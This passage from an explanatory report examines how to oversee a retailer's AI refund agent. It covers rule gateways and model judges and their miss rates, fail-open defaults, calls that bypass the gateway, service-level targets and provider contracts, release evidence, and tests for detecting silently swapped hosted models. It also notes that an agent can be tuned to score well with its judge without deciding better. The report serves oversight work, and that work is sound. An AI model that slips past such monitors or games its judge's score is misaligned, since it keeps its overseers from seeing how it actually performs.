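To automate "treat customers fairly", the retailer could use a proxy, a measurable condition that usually accompanies fairness. For example, it could require the agent to accept every claim within 30 days for a product the customer reports as faulty. An engine can check this condition exactly, but the result will sometimes be unfair. A customer whose coffee machine broke on day 20, while she was in hospital, may be refused on day 33. Another customer may drop his machine, report a fault and get his money back. The retailer can add exceptions as such cases come up, but only for situations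 its data can distinguish.

A platform can also have a model judge score each proposed action, and have the gateway block the action if the score passes a threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. Software can check exactly whether a transfer would exceed the daily cap for its recipient, but enforcing a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

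A judge can miss some share β of violations and block some share α of compliant actions. Ray applies a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that for any limit on β there is a lowest achievable α. Changing the threshold or combining judges cannot get below that minimum if they all use the same information. Catching more violations therefore eventually means blocking more compliant actions, up to the extreme of blocking everything, where β is 0 and α is 1. The retailer can lower the minimum only by giving the judge better information.

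False alarms also do more harm when a judge can block actions. The retailer's monitor produced about 1,000 false alerts a day for staff to read, but a blocker with the same error rate would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate actions a day, many of them for waiting customers.

Some systems therefore use a model judge only where fixed rules give no clear answer. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that checks each call against 170 rules and sends ambiguous cases to the judge. This keeps most decisions fast and repeatable. But questions of fairness will tend to be ambiguous, so they still depend on the judge.

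### Test results for Aegis and AgentSpec

Aegis extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, compares it with patterns typical of attacks and data leaks, and then applies the company's own policies. Nian and colleagues, some of whom built Aegis, report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but it could still have a substantial miss rate. If it missed a share p of all attacks, it would block 48 in a row with probability (1 − p)⁴⁸. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 6%, so at 95% confidence the miss rate could be as high as 6%, or about 1 attack in 16. This estimate assumes that the 48 attacks are a random sample of those the system will face, but the developers chose them from known techniques. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis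 may miss new variants, and Nian and colleagues say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

At 1.2%, the refund agent would have about 1,200 calls wrongly stopped each day, or 120 for each real violation. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six wrongly stopped calls. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%, or roughly 440 to 2,600 calls a day. Yuan and colleagues report that all six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. An agent that writes no database queries would not trigger this mistake, but it might trigger others.

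The retailer therefore has to measure the rate on its own traffic. Oathpost has an "observe" mode for this, in which the engine records what it would have decided but lets every action proceed. The results can still mislead because, as Ray points out, blocking changes what an agent proposes next. A refused agent may try again in another form, which a trial without refusals can't show.

The attack patterns in Aegis are also mostly irrelevant to the retailer's main problem. A refund on day 45 contains no suspicious text, so Aegis would stop it only if the retailer had added its 30-day rule and supplied the delivery date.

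The most reassuring result is how little delay these checks add. Yuan and colleagues estimate that a language model commonly takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a delay of 8.3 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds for another system that authorises each tool call, and Shaw measured medians between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds, depending on the interception point. The set-ups differ too much to rank the systems, but all these delays are short compared with the model's response time.

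Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. Its rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions by an agent controlling a robot, and all violations of traffic law in eight driving scenarios. But the rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot agent completed, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Hong and colleagues found no such drop, perhaps because their agents could try again after a refusal, while some AgentSpec rules end the task.

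AgentSpec used rules written by hand from descriptions of the risks in its tests, so its results mainly show that rules work against dangers somebody has foreseen. Even then, human inspectors judged 58 of the 333 programs that the rules flagged in the coding test to be harmless, and let them run. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did less well, catching 87% of the risky code and preventing violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios.

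### When the checker fails

A rule engine can crash or lose its network connection, so the company has to decide in advance what happens to tool calls while the engine is down. A fail-open system lets them proceed, and a fail-closed system refuses them.

The refund agent takes about 4,200 actions an hour, of which 0.4 on average break policy. If the failure is accidental, failing closed for an hour would hold up thousands of legitimate actions to prevent less than one violation, so the manager might reasonably prefer to fail open. But if someone can cause the failure deliberately, the usual violation rate is a poor guide to what will happen during that hour. A sensible compromise is to let the agent keep looking up orders but hold its payments.

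Designers disagree about what should happen by default when a check cannot be completed. Tallam's architecture fails closed, meaning it blocks the action. Oathpost by default fails open, meaning it allows the action, and raises an alert. It does this even for agents whose rules it is supposed to enforce, and Shaw advises companies to change that setting.

Shaw's own tests show why it matters whether a system fails open or closed. Shaw sent the same cases through Oathpost's four interception points and compared three of them with the fourth. In all 1,865 comparisons where both could carry the case, the decisions and reasons were identical. But a defect in one interception point's preliminary check kept certain unusual inputs from reaching the decision point. When set to fail closed, the system refused these calls without recording a decision. When set to fail open, it let them through, also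 without recording a decision, and only increased a counter of missing evidence. The policy and the rule engines worked correctly throughout. Shaw found the defect with computer-generated test cases after the hand-written ones had missed it.

An engine can also keep running and give wrong answers. Oathpost guards against this by evaluating each request with two separately written engines and returning no decision if they disagree. To test this, Shaw introduced small faults into the engines' code, one at a time. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 66% made the engines disagree on at least one test case. Another 25% passed every test, although some of those changes may have had no effect on behaviour. Two engines don't protect against a mistake in the rule itself, such as an outdated approval threshold.

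### Actions that the gateway doesn't see

Like Microsoft's gateway, Aegis can't check calls that bypass it, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The retailer can close the older connection to its payment system by giving the payment credentials only to the gateway. The payment system will then reject requests from anywhere else.

A gateway works only for agents and connections the company knows about. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in governing their AI agents but actively monitored only about half of them. Unmonitored agents are unlikely to be behind a gateway.

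A call may also reach the gateway without the facts that a rule needs. In Shaw's example, a rule restricts where an agent may send data. If the interception point doesn't pass on the destination, Oathpost treats the rule as "not applicable" and allows the call. The retailer's rule avoids a similar mistake by holding any refund whose delivery date is missing. Shaw recommends checking, for each interception point, that every rule the company relies on can take effect there.

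### Harm built from permitted steps

A series of actions can do harm even if each one is permissible. In Tallam's example, an agent reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company, which may leak the material. Similarly, the refund agent might pay the same customer €150 on each of three orders in one afternoon. No supervisor would see any of these refunds, which total €450, because each is below €200.

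The retailer can catch this by keeping a running total for each customer and holding any refund that would take the day's total above a limit. Ray's analysis confirms that a gate can enforce such caps exactly, but someone first has to anticipate which total matters. AgentTrust also checks for seven known multi-step attack patterns, but its published tests examine one action at a time, so they can't show how much this detector helps.

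There are also policies that no gate can enforce, even with a complete memory and perfect information. Ray proves that a gate can prevent every violation without stopping any compliant action only if each violation becomes definite at a particular step that the gate can recognise and refuse. "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" does not meet this condition, and neither does a rule that every refunded product must eventually come back to the warehouse. When the agent proposes a refund, nobody has broken the second rule yet, and if the product never arrives, the money has already gone. The retailer could instead pay only after the warehouse has scanned the parcel. A gate can enforce that policy, but honest customers would wait longer for their money.

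## What does it mean to hold an AI system to a service level?

A retailer that pays refunds before parcels come back will take some losses, but it can count them and decide how many to accept. Engineers have a standard method for such decisions, developed to keep websites and other online services running.

### Uptime and the error budget

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, separates three terms that people often confuse. A service level indicator is a measurement, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective is a target for that measurement over a period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. A service level agreement is a contract with consequences for meeting or missing the target, often a rebate or a penalty. Google suggests asking what happens if the provider misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence,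 it is almost certainly an objective rather than an agreement.

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so an uptime objective of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime. This allowance is called the error budget. A company can count requests instead of minutes. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing the number of good events by the number of all events. With a 99.9% objective, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks has a budget of 3,000 errors, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

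Google considers 100% reliability the wrong target. Each further step towards it costs more and benefits users less. Changes are also the main source of outages, so a team that was allowed no failures could never change anything. While some of the budget for failures is left, engineers can release new features. When it runs out, a written policy may require them to halt changes or work only on reliability. Google also wants the target to have an owner with the authority to trade speed against reliability, because otherwise the target would be reported without affecting decisions.

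### When the measured quality is correctness

The retailer can apply the same method to its refund policy. Its agent takes 3,000,000 actions in 30 days, so a 99.9% objective permits 3,000 violations. The agent commits 300, a tenth of the budget, and passes. If those violations are wrongful refusals, the retailer owes refunds to 300 customers, and the passing score gives nobody a reason to look for those customers.

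The usual advice could even make things worse. When a service meets its target, needs little manual work and has satisfied customers, Google suggests either releasing changes faster or moving engineers to services that need them more. This makes sense for a website that occasionally fails to load, because the visitor can try again, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may accept the answer and never get her money.

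Wrong decisions are also harder to count than outages, because they produce no error code. Google says every system should track correctness, but that meeting a correctness target is usually not the job of its reliability engineers. One way it suggests to measure correctness is to feed the system cases with known answers, such as invented refund requests mixed in with real ones. The other is to work out the right answer for a sample of real cases by a separate method, which may be too slow or expensive to use on all of them. The invented requests give a fair score only if they resemble what customers send.

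The retailer also has to choose whether to count actions or requests. The coffee machine refund took five recorded steps, from the customer's message to the reply. If every request takes five actions, the agent handles 600,000 requests in 30 days. An objective of 99.9% of requests permits 600 violations, so the same 300 violations use half the budget, instead of the tenth they use when the retailer counts actions. Counting actions also rewards waste, because an agent that gets stuck and looks up one order forty times adds forty compliant actions to its score.

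### What model providers promise

Companies that build agents often rent the underlying model from a provider. The providers' published targets cover whether the model responds and, in some cases, how fast.

In its December 2025 service level agreement, Microsoft (2025) calculates the uptime of its Azure AI Foundry models from the share of requests that return an error code. Customers can claim back 10% of their fees if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% if it falls below 99%. Those who reserve capacity can also claim 10% if the model generates text too slowly in more than 1% of minutes. Neither measure depends on whether the model's answers are correct.

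OpenAI's terms are similar. *Fast mode for API Customers*, the price list for its faster service, includes a 99.9% uptime guarantee for every model. It also guarantees more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, but lists no speed guarantee for GPT-6 and later models. It has no column for the quality of answers. *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which describes OpenAI's reserved capacity for large customers, bases the speed guarantee on the median request in each five-minute period. Almost half of the requests could therefore be slower than the guaranteed speed without a breach. In a thread on the company's forum, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a customer complained that neither the model's responses nor the usage dashboard contained the data needed to check the speed guarantee. An OpenAI employee replied that only some contracts, typically those of larger customers, include a speed guarantee.

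Even an uptime guarantee can be weaker than it sounds, depending on how it defines downtime. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail on the server side, so a service that failed 4% of requests all month would have no downtime. An earlier version of Google Cloud's terms also required the failures to last at least five minutes.

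Anthropic offers less. Its *Service tiers* page lists "best-effort availability" for the standard service and a 99.5% target for the Priority Tier, which the company no longer sells. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Anthropic's programming interface at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. A 99.9% target would have allowed about two hours. As for quality, Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit their purposes. In its terms for schools, Anthropic adds that factual statements in outputs may be false and that users should check them independently.

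The providers are understandably cautious, since none of them knows the retailer's refund policy. The retailer would have to negotiate a guarantee of correct refunds with the software company that built the agent.

Microsoft's agreement contains a rare precedent for such a guarantee, covering its email filter. Customers can claim a credit if the filter's daily detection rate is below 99% of spam for more than a quarter of the month, or if it wrongly identifies more than 1 in 250,000 emails as spam. But customers must accept that the classification is "subjective" and that Microsoft will estimate the rates in good faith from evidence the customers supply. Microsoft also doesn't count legitimate email as wrongly identified if the filter delivers it to the junk folder. A retailer negotiating a similar guarantee for refunds should examine the exclusions, and who estimates the rates, at least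 as closely as the percentage.

### A contract language for agents

The gap in these contracts matters more because agents may soon hire other agents. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, ask whether agents from different developers can cooperate under explicit contracts, with reliability expectations comparable to those for ordinary software services. Jouneaux and Cabot (2025), in *AgentSLA*, propose a machine-readable language for writing such contracts.

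They start from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine main characteristics, including reliability and security. They add sustainability, which covers the environmental impact of training and running the model, and output properties, which include how concise and consistent its answers are. They also fit other qualities, such as fairness and autonomy (how often the agent needs a person's input), into the existing characteristics. Their quality model includes accountability, but defines it as tracing who did what through the AI system, which is much narrower than Bovens's definition.

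An AgentSLA contract names the agent, any conditions under which the guarantee applies, and one or more objectives. In simplified form, the sample clause is:

```
agent:      Agent 1
conditions: none
metric:     average time to first token, last 10 messages
objective:  less than 1 second
```

The language can also express drift by subtracting a metric's average in the previous period from its average in the current one. Each metric has a field for its uncertainty, because an AI system's behaviour varies. It also has a reference to whoever supplies the measurement and a score for that supplier's precision. The retailer could replace the waiting time with accuracy, which is on the list of metrics, and set the objective at 99.9%. But it couldn't define its own metric, such as the share of late claims the agent handled correctly.

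AgentSLA is still far from enforcing contracts. The published software only checks that a contract is well formed, and Jouneaux and Cabot leave the monitors to future work. An agent that receives such a contract today would ignore it, because the common protocol for communication between agents does not include it. The sample clause sets the uncertainty to zero, which is reasonable for measuring time, but the uncertainty in the refund agent's accuracy can be larger than the violation rate.

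### When an imperfect judge keeps the score

Suppose the retailer measures compliance with its automated monitor, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant actions. In 30 days the monitor flags 270 of the 300 violations and 29,997 of the 2,999,700 compliant actions, a total of 30,267. A dashboard that treats every flag as a violation will show about 99.0% compliance and ten times the permitted number of violations, when the agent has actually used a tenth of its budget.

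If the retailer knows the monitor's error rates, it can correct the figure. The flagged rate is the detection rate times the true violation rate, plus the false-flag rate times the share of compliant actions. Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Here the flagged rate is 1.0089%, so the true rate is (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.01%, which matches the correct count of 300 violations.

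However, the result is reliable only if the retailer knows the false-flag rate almost exactly. The table shows what the retailer would calculate from the same 30,267 flags if its figure for that rate were slightly wrong.

| Assumed false-flag rate | Calculated violations in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 3,667 |
| 0.99% | 637 |
| 1.00% (correct) | 300 |
| 1.01% | −37 |
| 1.10% | −3,074 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point can turn a comfortable pass into a failure, or produce a negative number of violations. An error in the detection rate has a much smaller effect. If the retailer assumed 80% instead of 90%, it would calculate 338 violations.

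To measure the false-flag rate to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to grade about 3.8 million compliant actions, more than the agent takes in a month. The rate could also change when the customers or products change.

People can answer the retailer's question with much less work by grading a random sample of actions. If they grade 5,000, there is a 91% chance that they will find at most one violation, which would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the agent is within its 99.9% objective. To estimate the number of violations, they could instead check 5,000 of the monitor's flags. They would expect to find about 45 real violations, which implies about 270 among all the flags. Dividing by the 90% detection rate gives an estimate of 300 violations in total, with a margin of roughly 80 either way. The false-flag rate no longer affects the estimate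 because people have removed the false flags, but the estimate would be too low if the monitor caught less than the assumed 90% of violations.

### What software can do about a missed target

Google describes a service level objective as part of a loop: measure the service, compare the result with the target, work out what to do, and do it. A platform can automate parts of this loop. If a badly worded update to the refund agent's instructions raises its violation rate to 1%, or 1,000 violations a day, the agent will use up its monthly violation budget in three days.

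The mildest response is an alert, for example when the agent uses a tenth of the monthly budget in one day. The platform could also throttle the agent by limiting how many actions it takes per hour, which reduces the damage but keeps customers waiting. Rolling back to the previous instructions would fix this particular fault, but not one caused by a new trick that fraudsters had learned.

Another option is to switch to a different model or agent. Jouneaux and Cabot envisage software that does this automatically when an agent misses its guarantees, but the replacement may have no track record with the retailer's customers. Software could also calculate a service credit, but under Microsoft's current terms the customer must file a claim with details of the incident, within 60 days for Azure services.

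These responses depend on an accurate count of violations. If the platform acted on the monitor's uncorrected flags, the budget would run out on the third day of every month, and the platform might roll back an agent that was working well. Automatic rollback therefore suits uptime better than correctness, where a person should usually confirm some of the violations first. Even a justified rollback changes only future decisions, so someone still has to find and pay the customers the agent has already refused.

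### Averages, gaming and credits

A good average can hide serious harm to a few people. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* warns that when a provider calculates availability across several instances of a service, the healthy ones can offset the failed ones. Good results for most customers can likewise offset violations that affect a few. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's actions concern customers who write in Portuguese, and all 300 violations occur in those actions. The violation rate for these customers is 1%, ten times what the objective permits, while the overall score is still 99.99%.

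Google's solution is to set separate targets, since "Not all requests are considered equal". The retailer could have one target for each language and a stricter one for wrongful refusals of large claims, which a single target would count the same as a mistaken €5 refund. But separate targets protect only the groups the company chooses to separate, and in Google's example premium customers get the higher target. Scores for small groups are also erratic. Google notes that a customer with very few requests will have either a perfect record or, after one failure, a terrible one.

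People may also game a target once their pay or reputation depends on it. A manager could improve the refund agent's score by passing difficult cases to staff, whose mistakes don't count toward it, or by defining violations more narrowly. An engineer could adjust the agent to score higher with the model judge without improving its decisions. A written definition of what counts makes such changes easier to notice, especially if someone outside the team does the counting.

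The problem with credits is that they go to the customer firm rather than the person harmed. Microsoft makes them the firm's only remedy for poor performance or availability, caps them at the monthly fee for the service and excludes losses suffered by end users. If the retailer pays €20,000 a month for a model, a 10% credit for an outage gives it €2,000. The agreement gives none of that to the woman who couldn't claim her €240 for the coffee machine, though she may have a legal claim against the retailer.

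### Why a flawed target can still help

Google would reply to such doubts that without an objective, nobody knows whether or when to act. A company without an objective also tolerates some violations, but nobody has had to say how many. Google recommends recording who wrote and approved each objective, the reasons for the number and the date of the next review. The retailer's audit committee could then ask the person who approved 99.9% why 3,000 violations a month were acceptable. Saying that the website uses the same figure would be a poor answer. If violations rose to 3,500 and nobody carried out the agreed response, the retailer's own documents would show the neglect.

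This is a good argument for having a target, but it does little for the 300 customers affected by violations in a month when the agent meets that target. The retailer can use the error budget to decide when to change the agent, and still correct every violation it finds, however much of the budget is left.

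## What evidence is recorded when code is committed and a system is deployed?

Each time the retailer changes its refund agent, it can record what it changed, how it tested the change and who approved it. These records are release evidence, the audit evidence produced when someone commits code or deploys a system. They are fairly easy to collect because software already carries out most of the steps. But they describe the agent at release, and its behaviour can change later without a new release.

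### From an edited file to a running agent

Suppose management lowers the approval threshold for refunds from €200 to €150. An engineer changes the number in the rule file. She also edits the agent's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every request, so that the agent tells customers how long approval will take. She then commits both changes, which saves them to the shared history of the code with her name, the time and an identifier computed from the contents.

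The commit starts a release pipeline, a series of mostly automatic steps that takes the new code to customers. The pipeline first tests the agent, for example on 200 invented refund requests with known correct answers. A gate stops the release if the agent scores below a required level. If the agent passes and a manager approves the release, the pipeline deploys the new version, which then handles real refunds.

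| Step | What the pipeline can record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Changed lines, author, time, reason for the change | Who changed the threshold, and why |
| Test | Every test case and result, including failed runs | How the agent did on those cases |
| Gate | Required score, actual score, approvals and waivers | Who let the version through, and on what grounds |
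| Build | Hashes of the code, prompt and rules; origin of the data; name of the model | What went into the version |
| Deployment | Version, time, place | Which version handled a given customer |

A waiver is a decision to release a version despite a failed test. If the agent fails some Portuguese test cases just before Christmas, a manager may release it anyway and have staff handle Portuguese messages for two weeks. The record should include the manager's name, the reason and an end date, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without one.

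The pipeline should also keep failed runs, because an agent's answers vary and the same version can fail one run and pass the next. Suppose the gate requires an agent to pass 98% of the 200 test cases, and the agent passes 97% on average. It has a 28% chance of passing the gate in a single run, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in three runs. If a team reruns the test until the agent passes and keeps only the last result, the record will be genuine but misleading.

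The retailer can compute a hash for its prompt, its rules and the documents the agent looks up, but not for a model that runs on a provider's computers, because the retailer has no copy of it. It can record only the model's name and the settings it requested.

### Signed build statements

An auditor also needs to know that the version in use came from the files the team tested. SLSA, a specification for protecting software on its way from source code to finished package, grades builds by how hard their records are to forge. The record, called provenance in SLSA's *Build*, identifies who or what built the package, by which process and from which source. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists, although it is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance, so anyone can detect later changes. This should deter employees who would risk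 their jobs by cheating. Level 3 also separates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps the software team controls. The current version of SLSA, 1.2, also covers the history of the source code.

The open-source project in-toto defines a format for signed statements about each step from commit to deployment, and lets a company specify which steps must happen and who may carry them out. Sigstore, also open source, issues short-lived signing certificates tied to an identity, such as an engineer's account or a pipeline, and records the signatures in a public log.

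A signed statement can show that the refund agent was built from the files the manager approved. The signature is still valid if those files wrongly allow refunds for 60 days instead of 30.

### A common format for the results

Many companies still write their compliance documents by hand, separately from the code, so the evidence may be six months old when an auditor asks for it. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating the evidence as the work is done, in a format called OSCAL. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed this format for security checks, and the US government's FedRAMP programme requires it for authorising cloud services. OSCAL has six types of document: a catalogue of controls, a selection of controls for a particular use, a description of how a system implements them,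 a test plan, the test results, and a list of repairs for failed controls.

The researchers add 16 properties that AI systems need. Four define the test's metric, comparison, threshold and target, which can be the data, the model or the whole system. Three cover the stage at which the test runs, its method and its period. Two give the severity of a failure and its effect, which can be a log entry, a warning or a blocked release. Four link the test to a risk, its treatment, a company policy and an objective. The last three record the reason for the threshold, the criterion for accepting any remaining risk, and consultation with the people concerned. These three are probably the most useful to an auditor, since they require the company to justify a threshold that it might otherwise have picked for convenience.

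The accompanying software has three layers. In the policy layer, the compliance team writes controls in a file kept beside the code. In the evidence layer, seven probes run during training and record items such as hashes of the data and model, a list of software components and the functions the code calls. In the enforcement layer, an engine calculates each metric, compares it with the threshold and records the result. If a control fails, the software automatically adds an entry to the list of repairs.

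Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested this on a credit-scoring model trained on a public set of 1,000 loan applicants. Four of the five controls passed. The fifth, which compared outcomes between age groups, failed because the ratio was 0.286, below the required 0.50. In blocking mode, the software would have stopped the training.

The gender control shows that a correctly formatted file does not guarantee a correct result. The paper's results table gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes the threshold of 0.80, but its text gives 0.787, which fails. The second figure comes from rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which appear to measure the wrong outcome. About 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good credit risks, so rates near 30% must be the shares of bad risks. The American four-fifths rule, which the paper cites for the threshold, compares how often each group gets the favourable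 result. Calculated that way, the ratio is about 0.90, which passes. The file still passed validation against the official OSCAL specification, because validation checks the file's structure and not the meaning of its numbers.

The second test used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. It produced 37 results for different age and gender groups, but the paper does not report how many passed. The test therefore shows that the format can hold such evidence, but it shows little about the model. Neither test involved a language model. The first author founded the company that develops the software, although the code is public, so others can check it.

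### From legal article to pass-or-fail test

Governance-as-Code, Paul and Nandy's framework for generative systems, follows the law more closely. It translates the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the retailer could use the same method. Each criterion is a Rego rule, and each check produces a record labelled with the relevant article of the Act. The checks run at three points.

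| Point of interception | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Origin of the data (7 criteria), register of risks (8) |
| Deployment gate | Resistance to attacks (9), bias in outputs (5) |
| In use | Human oversight (7), logging (7) |

After release, the framework's five drift signals, such as a changed hash of the documents a system consults, determine when to repeat an assessment.

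The Act often leaves the numbers open. It demands "appropriate levels" of robustness, for example, without defining them. Paul and Nandy calculate the share of attacks a system must withstand as

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the share that the provider claims in its documentation, the tolerance is the largest drop the company will accept, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. If the refund agent's provider claims 95%, the retailer tolerates a drop of 3 points and the floor is 90%, the threshold is 92%. A tolerance of 8 points would give 87%, so the floor of 90% applies instead. The framework records all three numbers with their sources so that an assessor can challenge them. The floor matters most because it limits how far a low claim by the provider or a high tolerance by the company can reduce the threshold.

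The framework matched the experts' manual audits on eight findings for a financial advice chatbot and four for a system that writes marketing texts. On the chatbot, it reduced the work from 72 hours to 18, of which people spent 14 reviewing the failures it had flagged. So automation greatly reduced the work of collecting evidence and left most of the remaining time for judgement, which seems a sensible division of labour.

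### What a sampling rate leaves out

Article 14 of the Act requires that a high-risk system can "be effectively overseen by natural persons". For systems that act too fast for a person to approve each action, Paul and Nandy rely on statistical sampling. The chatbot's team checked 50 of 12,000 answers a day, or 0.4%. Under the framework, this was far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If that means a margin of error of five percentage points, the team would need to check about 370 answers a day.

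By the same calculation, the retailer would need to review about 380 of its agent's 100,000 daily actions. It would then pass the test, but its reviewers would find a policy violation only about once every 26 days.

The sampling rate also doesn't measure whether oversight is effective. A reviewer who approves 380 actions in half an hour meets the quota, as does one who reads each customer's message. The framework's other oversight criteria help by requiring a record of interventions and a check that the queue doesn't outgrow the reviewers' capacity. But none of them tests whether a reviewer can recognise a wrongful refusal or would dare to stop the agent in the run-up to Christmas. An assessor could find out by sitting beside the reviewers for a day, and should treat the sampling rate as only one piece of evidence.

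### How release evidence goes stale

Paul and Nandy's chatbot illustrates two common causes. Every week, its team rebuilt the collection of documents the chatbot consulted, without a new assessment. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the share of answers with invented statements rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The team also edited the prompt three times in eight weeks. The version history recorded each edit, but none led to a compliance review.

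The retailer could lose track even more easily if a manager can edit the agent's prompt on a web page, outside the pipeline. The latest test report would then describe a prompt no longer in use. Because the retailer holds both the prompt and the documents, it can compare their current hashes with those in the release record every hour and investigate any difference.

A hosted model is harder to check. Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company pointed the name "chat-latest" to newer models in May, June, August and October, and recommends other names for production use. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the model behind each full model ID stays the same for as long as the ID exists, but the guarantee doesn't cover the shorter aliases the company accepts for some older models.

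An unchanged model can still behave differently when the software around it changes. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the refund agent used one of these models to judge photographs of damaged goods, tests from 23 September would have been out of date within two days. When OpenAI fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 in March, it told customers that no action was required. OpenAI announced both fixes, but customers can't count on an announcement every time.

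### Detecting a changed model from outside

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hosted models change without notice. The method sends a model the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely each of several possible tokens was under the model. These numbers fluctuate slightly from request to request, so the method compares their averages over time. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

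The researchers watched 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer a model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, and none at OpenAI. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, ranging from zero to 2.2 by provider. At the overall average, an endpoint would have a 35% chance of changing within six months of a release test. When they asked about some of the earlier changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have made no difference to customers.

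It also depends on providers returning log probabilities, which OpenAI does not offer for GPT-6 Astra. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts where two different first words of the response are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can then change which word is more likely. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method works best when the temperature, the setting for randomness, is at its minimum, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers set the temperature.

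Some sellers may swap models to save money. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test of whether they ran the advertised model. The test is probabilistic, so a failure does not prove a swap. Still, the model that the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% when accessed through Google. A retailer that buys access directly from a model's developer should be much safer, but it may not know where the company that built its agent buys access.

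An agent's choice of tools can help identify the model behind it. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 20 everyday tasks, each with several equally suitable tools, and records which tool it picks in 50 attempts at each task. It then compares these choices with those of a trusted copy. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When a provider had only added its own instructions to the right model, the test wrongly reported a swap in 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests. It could suit the refund agent well, although each audit takes 1,000 requests. The test is also designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate, so a nightly audit would produce a false alarm about every three weeks.

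A seller who uses a different model for only some of the answers is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that counts answers the advertised model would have been unlikely to write, after allowing for the different settings that honest providers use. With 200 requests, the test detected the replacement of 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 situations. But it almost never detected the replacement in one of the other situations, where an older release of the same model supplied 10% of the answers, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model, which rules out testing the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

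The retailer can add a simpler check by rerunning its 200 refund cases every night. This will miss many small changes to the model, but it focuses on the changes that matter to customers, whatever caused them.

### What a passed gate is worth

A passed gate shows only that the system passed the tests somebody wrote. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two mistakes from spring 2026 that passed the company's tests. In the first, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its programming agent, Claude Code, telling it to keep its texts short. Several weeks of internal tests found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. The second mistake was a bug that made the agent keep forgetting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug passed human and automated code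 reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

More tests would help, and Anthropic has promised to run a broad set for every change to that prompt. But a long list of passed tests may discourage people from looking further. Paul and Nandy consider misplaced confidence the main risk of their framework, and acknowledge that a pass certifies only that the framework's criteria were met.

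Even so, the case for recording evidence during the work is strong. Anthropic could trace the complaints to particular changes because it knew what it had altered and when. It then removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. Records made at the time are also harder to tailor to a dispute than a report written afterwards, provided nobody faked the results.

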